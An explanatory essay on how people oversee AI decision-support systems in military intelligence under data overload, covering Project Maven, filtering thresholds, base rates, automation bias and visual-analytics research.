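# Human oversight of AI decision support when there is more data than people can take in

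## Data overload and human oversight: the background

Armed forces and intelligence agencies collect more imagery, messages and reports than their staff can examine. They therefore use decision support systems, which are software that gathers, analyses or presents data, or recommends actions, for a person who then decides. Human oversight of such a system is people's ability to understand, question, correct or stop what it does or recommends. This is harder when they do not have time to look at most of the data behind the output.

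Data overload was a problem before today's AI. *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) describes an intelligence analyst who had 24 hours to report everything he knew about the command and control structures of a country that no analyst had ever monitored. Keyword searches in one database at his site returned 42,000 documents. He estimated that he could scan 15,000 messages in a day, or about one every two seconds for eight hours. At that rate, he could have scanned little more than a third of the documents by the deadline, and he could in theory have searched other databases too.

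Patterson and colleagues define data overload as a condition in which a practitioner, even with help from tools and colleagues, finds it extremely hard to pick out the significant part of a vast body of data and assemble it into a coherent assessment. Overload depends on the volume of data, and also on what the job demands, how people do it and what tools they have. After the Cold War, analysts who had followed a few adversaries had to give quick answers to questions about places outside their expertise. Becoming an expert took about seven years. At the National Air Intelligence Center, a US Air Force agency, 30% of the analysts would be eligible to retire within five years. Many of their replacements would be military personnel on postings of three or four years, who normally spent the first year obtaining a security clearance.

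The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which operates US spy satellites, has added more than 200 satellites over the last several years and expects that growth to exceed what human operators can effectively manage (NRO, 2026). *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) calls the general pattern the data availability paradox, in which technology keeps increasing the data people can reach but does little to help them interpret it. One of the paper's examples is the lightning strike on the Apollo 12 spacecraft, when all the alarm lights came on at once and, as a controller recalled, "were absolutely no help at all".

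### From sensor to decision

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on the Pentagon's rules, describes a hypothetical case in which a satellite image of camouflaged vehicles feeds into a strike plan. The case starts late in the process, so the earlier steps need filling in.

The first step is collection, in which someone tasks a satellite to pass over the site and can task it again if the picture is poor. Detection software then compares shapes in the image with examples in its training data and marks some of them as probable vehicles, each with a score. An analyst can check the marks against the image, and engineers can test the software beforehand on images whose contents they know. The system then filters the images by setting aside every one whose score falls below a threshold, and nobody sees those images unless they look for them. People can intervene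 by moving the threshold or sampling the images set aside, but no particular image prompts them to do so. The NRO is also putting recognition software on the spacecraft themselves. A filter there could discard images before any analyst could sample them.

The images that pass join a queue in ranked order. Ranking removes nothing, but an analyst with time for 50 items is unlikely to reach the 900th. Users can re-sort the queue or ask what determines the order. The next step is display. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's hypothetical case, analysts see a ranked list of targets that the system has compiled from satellite imagery, intercepted messages and social media posts. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian buildings. The analysts can open the sources or accept the entry without opening them.

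Most of the memo's example involves human judgement. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available platforms with munitions to produce proposed plans, which the military calls courses of action. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The revised plan includes a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the chance of the target escaping against the greater danger to civilians. The plan goes ahead only if the commander approves it.

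That last stage separates decision support from an autonomous weapon, according to Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. If a weapon that selects its own targets misidentifies something, it can use force at once, whereas a decision support system's mistake causes harm only if a person acts on it. But before anyone acts, the system may describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict developments such as where enemy troops will move, or recommend a response. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the system has already structured the choice by the time a person makes it.

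The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a related concern about systems that merge several steps into one output. Its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) warns that where people once took part in each step, the person at the end may only be able to approve or reject a finished plan, based on a single judgement about whether to trust the system. Both warnings are based on how the systems are built, and only observation can show how often people in that position catch mistakes.

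### Three diagnoses of overload

Woods and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses of data overload, and each points designers towards a different remedy.

Woods and colleagues argue that designers can't solve data overload by treating it as clutter and showing less. In the early 1980s, this approach led to guidelines that limited how many pixels a display could light at once. Data that a designer takes off one display turns up on another, and the user has to navigate between them. Worse, some of what the designer removes as unimportant will turn out to matter. Before 1997, reports about Laurent Kabila would have looked minor to anyone following Zaire. Then he emerged as leader of the rebels in its civil war, and his old ties to Ugandan and Rwandan leaders helped to explain his rise.

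Data overload can also be a workload bottleneck, in which the analyst could make sense of each document but has too many to open in the time available. Designers respond with search tools, scores that rank documents by likely relevance, and software agents that monitor for new data and notify the user. Woods and colleagues accept that such automation is necessary but argue that it is not enough. Their evidence comes largely from aircraft cockpits and operating theatres, where automation meant to relieve busy people also gave them new things to monitor and new judgements to make. Woods, Patterson and colleagues (2002), in a shorter paper of the same title, add that users must be able to see what the automation is doing and redirect it. Relevance scores differ from automation such as autopilots, so the lessons from those settings may not fully apply to them.

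They favour the explanation that people struggle to find the significant data when nobody knows in advance which data will matter. The importance of a piece of data depends on other data, the situation and who is asking, so a rule fixed beforehand will sometimes select the wrong things. The remedy that follows is to organise the data instead of reducing it, by building displays around the events and relationships that matter in a given field, so that a knowledgeable person can notice anything unexpected.

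More than one of these can be true at once. The analyst with 42,000 documents faced a bottleneck, but faster reading would have helped him only partly, because nobody had followed the country before and he had little basis for telling important documents from routine ones. When Woods and colleagues were writing, search software mostly matched keywords and counted words. A current language model can summarise all 42,000 documents, which eases the bottleneck, but it is less clear that the summary would include what he did not know to ask for.

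### In the loop, on the loop, and levels of automation

Official documents describe the human role in terms of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines the terms as the Pentagon applies them to weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, operators monitor the weapon and can halt an engagement. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. The terms apply loosely to decision support, where a person in the loop must approve each action and a person on the loop monitors and can intervene. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on weapon autonomy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it does not cover decision support.

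Decision support by definition leaves the decision to a person, so saying that a person is "in the loop" does little to distinguish a good arrangement from a bad one. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the metaphor does not even fit. It comes from control engineering, where a sensor reads the state of a machine, a controller responds, an actuator changes the machine and the sensor reads the result. An operator can be part of that loop. A decision system draws on information from many different sources, and nobody routinely expects the decision to flow back to each of them, so there is no loop for a person to be in. This argument seems a little too strong for targeting, because the cycle that Blanchard and Bruun describe ends with an assessment of the attack, which is a kind of feedback. However, that feedback is poor for oversight because it covers only what the force struck, leaving out anything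 the filter discarded.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. At the lowest level of its ten-level scale, the computer offers no assistance. At successively higher levels, it narrows the options to a few, suggests one, or carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the highest level, it decides everything and acts on its own.

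Under this scheme, a promise that a person approves every strike limits automation of the decision and the action, but not of the two earlier functions. A commander may therefore make the whole decision while software does nearly all the gathering and analysis behind it. The scale is still in use. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to systems that combine computation with interactive displays. The review found only five of the ten levels, and researchers had paid less attention to the higher ones, where software selects and executes an action itself.

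Tolk and Kunde (2010), reporting in *Decision Support Systems* on studies for the German defence ministry, adopt a NATO distinction between simple, automatable and complex decisions. A decision is simple when knowing the facts is enough to settle it, and automatable when the facts would settle it but are not yet available. Software can take over both. Complex decisions stay with the commander, though software may support them. It therefore matters a great deal who classifies each decision. For example, dropping a low-scoring image from a queue looks like a simple decision, but it is not one if an experienced analyst would have recognised something in the image.

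### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A system that selects items can make two kinds of error. A miss is a relevant item that the system fails to flag, such as an early report on Kabila that a filter drops because he is a minor figure. A false alarm is an irrelevant item that it flags. When Patterson and colleagues built a database on the failed launch of an Ariane rocket for an experiment, their searches also returned articles about women named Ariane. Raising the threshold for flagging items produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The effect of a given threshold on the person reading the output depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are relevant before filtering.

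Suppose that 420 of the analyst's 42,000 documents were relevant, a base rate of 1%, and that a classifier flagged 90% of the relevant documents and 5% of the others. He would receive 2,457 documents, well under what he could scan in a day. Of these, 378 would be relevant and 2,079 would be false alarms, and he would never see the other 42 relevant documents. With a higher threshold, the classifier might flag 70% of the relevant documents and 1% of the others. He would then receive about 710 documents, 41% of them relevant, but would miss 126 relevant ones.

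Now go back to the lower threshold and let the base rate fall to 0.1%, or 42 relevant documents in all. The classifier is exactly as good as before, yet fewer than 2 in every 100 documents it flags are relevant. In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of relevant items that the system flags and f the share of irrelevant items that it flags, then the relevant share of what a person sees is

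bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

When b is very small, as it usually is for anyone watching for rare events, the false alarms in the second term of the denominator far outweigh everything else.

Human reviewers can reject false alarms because the system shows them those items, but even a very careful reviewer cannot correct a miss without going back to the items the system discarded.

Automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, also weakens the check on false alarms. For example, an analyst might read "missile launcher, 92%" beside a detection and pass the detection on without opening the image, which shows a fuel truck. The ICRC notes that such overreliance is more likely when the output fits what the user already expects. Blanchard and Bruun warn that, at the extreme, the person passively approves whatever the system recommends.

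### Four views of what to do

Many military leaders want machines to filter and rank information, and people to make decisions about what gets through. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote US admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI tools reduce processes that took hours or even days to seconds. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government, also expects AI to do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster".

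Supporters of visual analytics, which combines computation with interactive displays that a person explores, want people to do more of the selecting. They draw much of their argument from Woods and colleagues. Others would send only the riskiest items to reviewers, so that scarce attention goes where an error would do the most harm. A third group relies less on vigilance at the moment of decision and more on limits on use, testing and trained users. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes this approach in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025). It asks militaries to consider the scope of a system and the quality of its data, to train and certify users, and to give units a responsible AI officer who documents flaws and mistakes.

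The people who hold these views disagree about facts at least as much as about values. One question is whether anyone can say in advance what will matter. If so, a filter loses little, and elaborate displays may not be worth building. Another is whether people catch a machine's errors when they have the chance. If they do, a final approval is worth a good deal, but if they mostly do not, the safeguards have to come earlier. Reviewing the riskiest items depends on a machine estimating the risk of items nobody has looked at, so important ones could still be missed. The ICRC wants militaries to preserve enough time for people to deliberate, and it is unclear how much of the time saving that Cooper describes would remain if they did.

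## The case for letting machines filter and rank

In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, has about 16,000 staff across all roles. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, gave that figure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*.

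Hiring will not close a gap of that size. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) covers a speech by Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first large effort to automate the work and considered hiring even 1,000 more analysts neither realistic nor feasible.

A filter will lose some things that matter, but without one, nobody would look at most of the data. According to CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and no one reviewed any of the footage. This seems the best point in favour of filtering, because discarding an image is a loss only if a person would otherwise have opened and understood it.

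### What Maven's founders and users argue

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to act on this reasoning. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted to turn the department's "enormous volume of data" into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". The team's first task was limited to supplying software that detected and classified objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State and alerted analysts to them.

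Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor also said that AI would not be "selecting a target" in combat any time soon and would complement the human operator. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* later reported that analysts had sorted 40% more imagery in a year with help from computer vision. That is a real gain in volume, but the figure doesn't measure how well anyone understood the images.

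In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, Cukor said that before the project, people spent 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analysing it. These numbers are surely rough, and Cukor has a stake in the project. But if they are even close, software that halved the time spent gathering data would raise the share of the day left for analysis from 3% to just over 50%. NGA hopes for the same gain, writing in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that machines can "liberate analysts to focus on critical projects and intelligence assessments".

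Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, arrived at a similar division of labour. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned their study, which they summarised for the website about:intel. Practitioners told them that data overload was the biggest technical challenge facing British intelligence. The researchers doubted that software could predict who would become a terrorist, since terrorists fit no consistent profile. They saw more promise in software that collates material from many sources and flags items for experienced people to review.

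Marlin (2018) points out in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Minimize Information Overload and Cognitive Biases* that people are also poor filters. Marlin, a US Army major, draws on the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, who argued that analysts tend to perceive what they expect to perceive. Heuer thought seasoned analysts might be more prone to this because their assumptions had served them well. In Marlin's view, software goes through everything indiscriminately, but that is only partly true of a detector trained on those same analysts' labels. The detector still applies the same test to the ten-thousandth image as to the first, and engineers can measure its errors and correct them for every user at once.

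It is less certain that filtering will free up time for thought. Marlin quotes John Gannon, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, as saying that an earlier wave of technology made analysts more efficient but also made their customers more demanding and their workload heavier. The same could happen again. NGA expects that its data could triple within five to ten years, in which case even Cukor's most hopeful figure would only keep the reviewed share where it is now. Commanders may also use the time saved to make decisions faster. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) says Army leaders hope that units using Maven can make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. One person making those decisions in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each, and a team of 20 dividing them up would have 72 seconds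 for each.

### How the filters work

Suppose an agency wants to find mobile missile launchers. The oldest technique it could use is a keyword profile, a search that runs continuously. An analyst lists terms, such as the launcher's model number, the unit that operates it and the factory that makes it, and adds rules, such as requiring a report to mention the unit and at least one of the other two. Software compares every incoming report with the profile and forwards the matches, while the rest stay in the database. Anyone can read the profile and see exactly why the software forwarded a report. However, the software will not forward a report that uses the crew's nickname for the launcher, and an analyst who has never heard the nickname can't add it.

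Object detection needs examples instead of words, so analysts draw boxes around launchers in old images and label each one. Whitworth described people with 30 or 40 years' experience passing on their knowledge this way. Engineers then train a neural network by adjusting it until its boxes and labels match the analysts' as closely as possible, and they test it on images they kept out of the training. To search a new satellite image, software cuts it into small squares called tiles. The network returns any boxes it has drawn in each tile, with a class and a score for each box.

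The objects NGA looks for are tiny. Whitworth said a traveller's face fills about 80% of an airport camera's view, whereas NGA's objects fill about 0.00002% of an image, or one part in five million. He had deliberately blurred that figure. Detectors are also limited to the classes on their list. Project Maven began with 38, and a detector with those labels will either ignore a new type of vehicle or give it one of the labels it already has.

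Scores usually run from 0 to 1. Analysts can read them as probabilities only if engineers have checked that, for example, about 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 contain launchers. Even then, the scores may match the actual rates in the test images but not in images of snow-covered ground. With a threshold of 0.5, the analyst's screen shows a box scored 0.51 but not one scored 0.49.

A ranked queue avoids this cliff by sorting the boxes by score, highest first. Designers often add other factors to the ranking, such as how recent the image is or the commander's priority for that type of target. Analysts will still not reach the end of a long queue, but the cut-off depends on how many analysts are available. At 30 seconds an item, each analyst gets through 960 in an eight-hour shift. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA received "millions of detects" a day and was using AI to sift through those as well,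 so one AI filter may now be processing the output of another.

Merging shortens the queue by combining reports of the same object. Suppose a drone films a launcher at 10:02, a radar satellite picks up a large vehicle 80 metres away at 10:05, and someone makes a radio call from the same wood. Software compares the times, positions and types, allowing for each sensor's error and for how far a vehicle could have driven in between, and estimates how likely it is that all three reports describe one object. If the likelihood is high enough, the analyst sees a single entry with three sources. That entry is also stronger evidence than any single report, since a camera and a radio receiver rarely make the same mistake. Palantir, the company that built the Maven Smart System, describes a related step for text in its own essay for about:intel. Software turns documents and tables into persons, objects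 and events and draws the relationships between them.

Merging can also go wrong in either direction. If the software combines two launchers parked side by side, one of them is missing from the list entirely, rather than listed with a low score. If two reports come from the same drone video and the software counts them as independent, one sighting looks like two.

Language models can replace the queue with a few paragraphs. When an analyst asks about launcher activity this week, the software typically searches a database for passages that resemble the question, keeps the best matches and gives them to the model to summarise. This filters the material twice. The search drops whatever falls below its cut-off, and the model leaves out most of what remains because a summary must be much shorter than its sources. If the model reduces 300 reports to one page, it will probably omit a stray sentence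 about a unit ordering winter tyres in July.

A language model's summary filters by omission, which is harder to inspect than filtering by a threshold. Someone can look up a threshold, and the images below it keep their scores. A summary has no such number, and a slightly different question may produce a different selection. Small Wars Journal's *Drowning In Data* (2026), by the former intelligence analyst Jared Martin, warns that language models can fabricate plausible information. A reader can catch a fabrication by opening the cited report, but nothing in the summary prompts them to look for what it left out.

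### The Maven Smart System

"Maven" now refers to at least two easily confused things. NGA Maven finds objects in imagery and video. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains that the Maven Smart System combines those detections with other intelligence and with data about friendly forces. Planners can choose which datasets to see.

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*, the Smart System began in late 2020 in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In 2022, the Pentagon divided the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took the imagery models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026,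 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered that the Smart System move entirely to that office and become a program of record, a formal acquisition programme in the Pentagon's budget.

CSIS describes how the system combines the techniques. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources say the number has grown a lot since. Detection models search live video from drones and satellites and put a yellow box around each possible target. A person can confirm or correct the label. The target also appears on a map that can show friendly forces and civilian populations. When a user selects the target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result, all in the same interface.

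Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that this process used to involve eight or nine systems, with "humans literally moving detections left and right". Those transfers wasted time, but they also meant that a person handled each detection, so the ICRC's worry about systems that merge several steps into one applies here. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence for speed is an exercise in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000, but it gives no separate measure of judgement.

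Maven's newer tools use language models. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio supplies interactive assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, said that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns in them over time. Maven Logic lets people build and release functions that rely on language models without writing code. This is convenient, but it allows many more people to create filters, and some of them will have no way to test what their filters drop.

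Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this work. Anthropic then refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon moved Maven to other suppliers. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief as saying that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Speed and preference are reasonable things to compare, but two models will rarely write the same summary of the same 300 reports, so changing suppliers can change what gets left out without anyone deciding that it should.

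The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Officials credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, between those months. Earlier growth is hard to measure because Whitworth gave a figure of 20,000 active users for NGA Maven in May 2025, while CSIS gives the same figure for the Smart System.

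Since 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps has offered Maven Smart System accounts to authorised staff at every level (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard included the system in its plans in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley has said that the Pentagon is also finding uses for it in logistics, readiness and budgeting (summarised in Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

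Growth on this scale changes the relationship between the people who build the filters and the people who depend on them. Early on, Project Maven's developers built prototypes in short cycles and users tested them continuously. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists contrasts this method with the Pentagon's usual practice of finishing each stage before starting the next. Continuous testing by users is a good way to find out that a detector keeps missing something, but it is presumably much harder with 100,000 users, most of whom will never meet anyone who trained the models.

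### Choosing a threshold

Suppose software cuts a day's imagery into a million tiles, and 100 of them contain one target each. With a fairly low threshold, the detector flags 90% of the target tiles and 1% of the other 999,900, which gives 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. With a stricter threshold, it flags 60% of the target tiles and 0.01% of the rest, which gives 60 true alerts and about 100 false ones. These rates are illustrative, and the table is based on a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each tile.

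| | Tiles to review | Targets among them | Review time | Targets never shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000,000 | 100 | 8,333 hours | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 10,089 | 90 | 84 hours | 10 |
| Stricter threshold | 160 | 60 | 80 minutes | 40 |

Without a filter, one person would need about four working years to review everything. Either threshold greatly reduces that time, which is the simplest argument for filtering. The choice between the two thresholds is much less obvious. The lower one finds 30 more targets but takes nearly 83 more hours, or about two and three-quarter hours of review per extra target. That is worthwhile if the targets are missile launchers preparing to fire and the agency has the staff, but it may be a poor use of analysts if the targets are parked trucks.

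The comparison also depends on time. A single analyst working through 10,089 alerts in no particular order would need more than ten shifts, and many launchers would have moved by then. With the stricter threshold, the analyst would find 60 targets in a morning. A ranked queue would be better than either, because the analyst could review the same 160 tiles first and then continue down the list until the shift ended. This works only if the system keeps the lower-scoring tiles and lets people see them.

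Users' complaints will tend to push the threshold upwards, because analysts see all the false alarms but don't see the targets the detector misses. At the stricter setting, more than a third of the alerts are real, so the detector seems good. At the lower setting, it finds 50% more targets but seems terrible, because fewer than one in a hundred alerts are real.

Checking a random sample of the discarded tiles would not correct this impression. At the stricter setting, only about one discarded tile in 25,000 contains a target, so a reviewer would need more than 200 hours, on average, to find one. Engineers would learn more by sampling tiles that scored just below the threshold, or by running the detector on test images whose contents they already know.

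Choosing a threshold is therefore a decision about how many targets to miss in order to save time, and it is often unclear who makes that decision before the analyst starts work. Martin recommends sending people only the cases that exceed "preset relevance thresholds", so that they can concentrate on high-stakes judgements, but does not say who should preset them. CSIS, in its account of the Maven Smart System, does not say who sets the thresholds either. It could be the engineers who release a model, the office that runs the programme, a commander's staff or the individual user. The commander knows the consequences of missing a launcher and how many analysts are on shift, so it seems right for the commander to choose, but only with the model's error rates from the engineers.

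Some of the relevant information already reaches users. Whitworth said that Maven gives confidence levels to the officer who can authorise a strike. NGA had accredited two detection models by May 2025, and it now attaches a standard disclosure to machine-generated intelligence, according to Executive Gov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*. Palantir's essay describes a tool that lets oversight staff without programming skills search records of user and administrator actions. If changing a threshold counts as an administrator action, those records could show who changed it and when.

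Confidence levels, however, describe only the items on the screen. The RUSI researchers worried that a system would screen out relevant information as statistically insignificant, and a commander can't judge that risk from the alerts alone. A more useful display at the stricter setting would also show that about 40 in every 100 targets of this kind will not appear.

People outside the military can see even less. The Chief Digital and AI Office became the SIO after a rebrand that President Trump ordered. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the SIO to share more with the public, as the old office did.

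## The case for visual analytics

Suppose a bakery near an army barracks doubles its bread deliveries. An analyst looking for missile launchers would rank a report of this near the bottom, and would usually be right. But if last month's satellite images showed the barracks empty, the report may be the most important of the day, because it would mean somebody has moved in.

Woods and colleagues call this context sensitivity. The satellite images make the bread important here, but it would mean less just before a public holiday, when bakeries bake more anyway, and nothing to someone studying steel output. Its importance also depends on how far the work has got, because small signs count for more once the analyst suspects that a unit is hiding nearby. Woods and colleagues conclude that working out which parts of the data deserve a look is harder than finding a particular document, and they want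 displays that help people do it.

### Why cleverer filters still miss things

Filters and ranked lists apply priorities set in advance, usually from general considerations such as which weapons are most dangerous. The priorities work well while new situations resemble old ones. When the situation changes, someone has to notice that the priorities are out of date, but the evidence may be at the bottom of the list because those same priorities ranked it there. This seems the strongest part of the argument, because the problem can arise however carefully people chose the priorities.

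Software can also select documents whose wording resembles a query, but Woods and colleagues thought a text's statistical properties were a weak guide to its meaning. A search for "garrison strength" would miss the bakery report, which contains neither word, but might return an article about the walls of a garrison church. Search engines also combined many factors into a single score, so an analyst couldn't tell whether a document ranked low because it was old, short or written in unfamiliar terms.

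To decide what to examine, a more intelligent program would still need some model of how context affects importance. Woods and colleagues argue that in any realistic setting this model can only be approximate. The program may work well until it meets circumstances its designers did not consider, and then break down.

Heuer's work on analysts' expectations suggests that people rely on approximate models too. The argument therefore shows that filters will miss things, but not that people with good displays would miss less. Woods and colleagues reply that people are the only known system that can pick out what is interesting in a natural scene, even though what is interesting keeps changing. A driver, for example, ignores dozens of pedestrians and notices the one stepping off the kerb.

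### What language models change

The point about similarity is now the most outdated. *VisPile* (Coscia and Endert, 2025) describes a workspace where analysts sort documents into piles and ask a language model about each pile. Its search function turns the query and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the documents by how closely their lists match the query's. A search for "missing employees" can find relevant documents that never mention them explicitly. It can also miss relevant documents. In the paper's worked example, looking up a person's name in a database of extracted facts found documents that the search by meaning had missed.

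Current language models can do more than match meanings. Given both the bakery report and the satellite report, a good one would very probably connect them. In *Semantic Prompting*, Tang, Tahmid and colleagues (2026) argue that older techniques, such as adjusting the weights of individual terms, often failed to capture what an analyst was trying to do. The researchers instead use a language model to infer the analyst's intent. The claim that only people can judge importance in context is now hard to defend.

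However, the model has to receive both reports. The analyst with 42,000 documents had about 882 million possible pairs, and the combination that mattered might have involved three or four documents. Models can process many documents at once, but at the scale of a whole agency, a step that takes less computation will probably still filter the documents first. If that step scores reports one at a time, the bakery report may never reach the model that could have connected it to the other report.

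Some of the context is not in the database. A commander may have changed plans this morning, or an analyst may distrust a source for reasons nobody wrote down. People can enter this information, but only if they realise it matters. The goals may also be unsettled. Görg, Kang and colleagues, in *Visual Analytics Support for Intelligence Analysis*, followed three teams of student analysts through a ten-week term and found that analysis often meant deciding what to research, what to collect and which criteria to use. A model can suggest criteria, but it cannot apply them until someone has chosen them.

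Even a model that selected documents more accurately than any analyst would sometimes miss a relevant one, and people who saw only its selection could not correct the mistake. For human oversight, this problem seems more important than whether people or machines judge context better. It is a reason to let people see the surrounding data even when the model's selection is usually good.

### Roles for machines and people

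Woods and colleagues prefer roles in which software is useful without always having to be right. They oppose assigning each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, because they think this leads designers either to rely on immature software or to expect too much of human experts.

One role for the software is to organise reports. An analyst could label some of them "key" or "conflicting", and the software would arrange the rest around those labels. It could also lay reports out by source, date, length and keyword instead of giving each an overall quality score. The analyst would then weigh those factors, perhaps trusting an old report from a good source in one case and a recent report from a doubtful source in another.

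The software can also act as a critic, pointing out parts of the data that the analyst has not explored, and it can suggest alternative explanations. If the analyst thinks a missile unit has occupied the barracks, the software might suggest a construction crew and point to reports of cement deliveries. A good reason to prefer these roles to filtering is that a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes, while a bad filtering decision can remove the only report that mattered. However, analysts will soon ignore suggestions if they are usually wrong.

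People still frame the question, weigh conflicting sources and decide what to believe. Woods and colleagues would judge a tool by whether it widens the search, brings up important information nobody thought to look for, and helps people keep track of conflicts. They consider it particularly hard to help people notice a late report that overturns an earlier one.

A visual analytics display would use a model of the field to structure the data. For the Ariane rocket failure, it might group reports by launch programme and show the burst of coverage that followed the accident. The display should emphasise anything that departs from expectations and let people notice changes outside the part they are viewing. It still relies on a designer's model, so it could also mislead people, but they can still find the data even if it is poorly arranged.

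### The origins of visual analytics

These ideas gained a large sponsor, the US Department of Homeland Security, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004 the department set up the National Visualization and Analytics Center, led by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The centre's advisory board chose about 25 experts to write a research agenda within nine months. They included Woods, Stuart Card of the Palo Alto Research Center and John Stasko of Georgia Tech. The panel held two three-day workshops and spent about half that time learning from experienced instructors what analysts and emergency responders needed.

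*Illuminating the Path* (2005), from the National Visualization and Analytics Center, called for tools that would help people "detect the expected and discover the unexpected". Filters can detect the expected well, but the unexpected is much harder to specify in advance.

In the panel's scheme, the computer finds patterns and organises information, and the analyst supplies knowledge that helps it organise the information better. The tools should also keep rival explanations in view, so that analysts return to them and ask, "If I were wrong, how would I know?" The panel thought existing methods could handle collections of up to about a million documents. These methods failed with larger and faster-changing mixtures of data, which the department most needed to analyse.

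### The sensemaking loop

Much of the field builds on a model of analysts' work by Card and Peter Pirolli, who broke the job down into tasks and had people think aloud. In the barracks example, the analyst filters incoming messages, searches for more and puts anything promising into a store called the shoebox. The analyst then moves relevant passages into an evidence file and arranges the evidence in a schema, such as a timeline of bread deliveries and vehicle sightings. The analyst uses the timeline to form hypotheses and puts the best-supported one in a briefing. At any step, the analyst may need to return to an earlier one.

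Pirolli and Card group these steps into a foraging loop, which runs from searching to the schema, and a sensemaking loop, which runs from the schema to a finished explanation. While foraging, analysts divide their time between widening the search, narrowing it and reading what they have. In *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, Rojo summarises where Pirolli and Card thought tools could help most. Highlighting names makes scanning faster, and a large display can hold more evidence and hypotheses than a person can remember. People also tend to ignore evidence against the explanation they favour, and tools can direct their attention to it.

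The National Visualization and Analytics Center also describes earlier work by Russell and colleagues, who used the term "residue" for data that do not fit a person's schema. When enough residue builds up, people change the schema to accommodate it. This makes the case against early filtering more precise, because a filter based on the analyst's first schema would tend to discard the residue that should have changed that schema.

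Not everyone thinks the loop describes real work. Görg and colleagues report that Kristan Wheaton, who taught intelligence studies at Mercyhurst College, thought that modelling, collection, analysis and production went on in parallel, with the emphasis shifting over time. The student teams they observed there worked in much the same way. The students also used many small tools and did not want a single large system.

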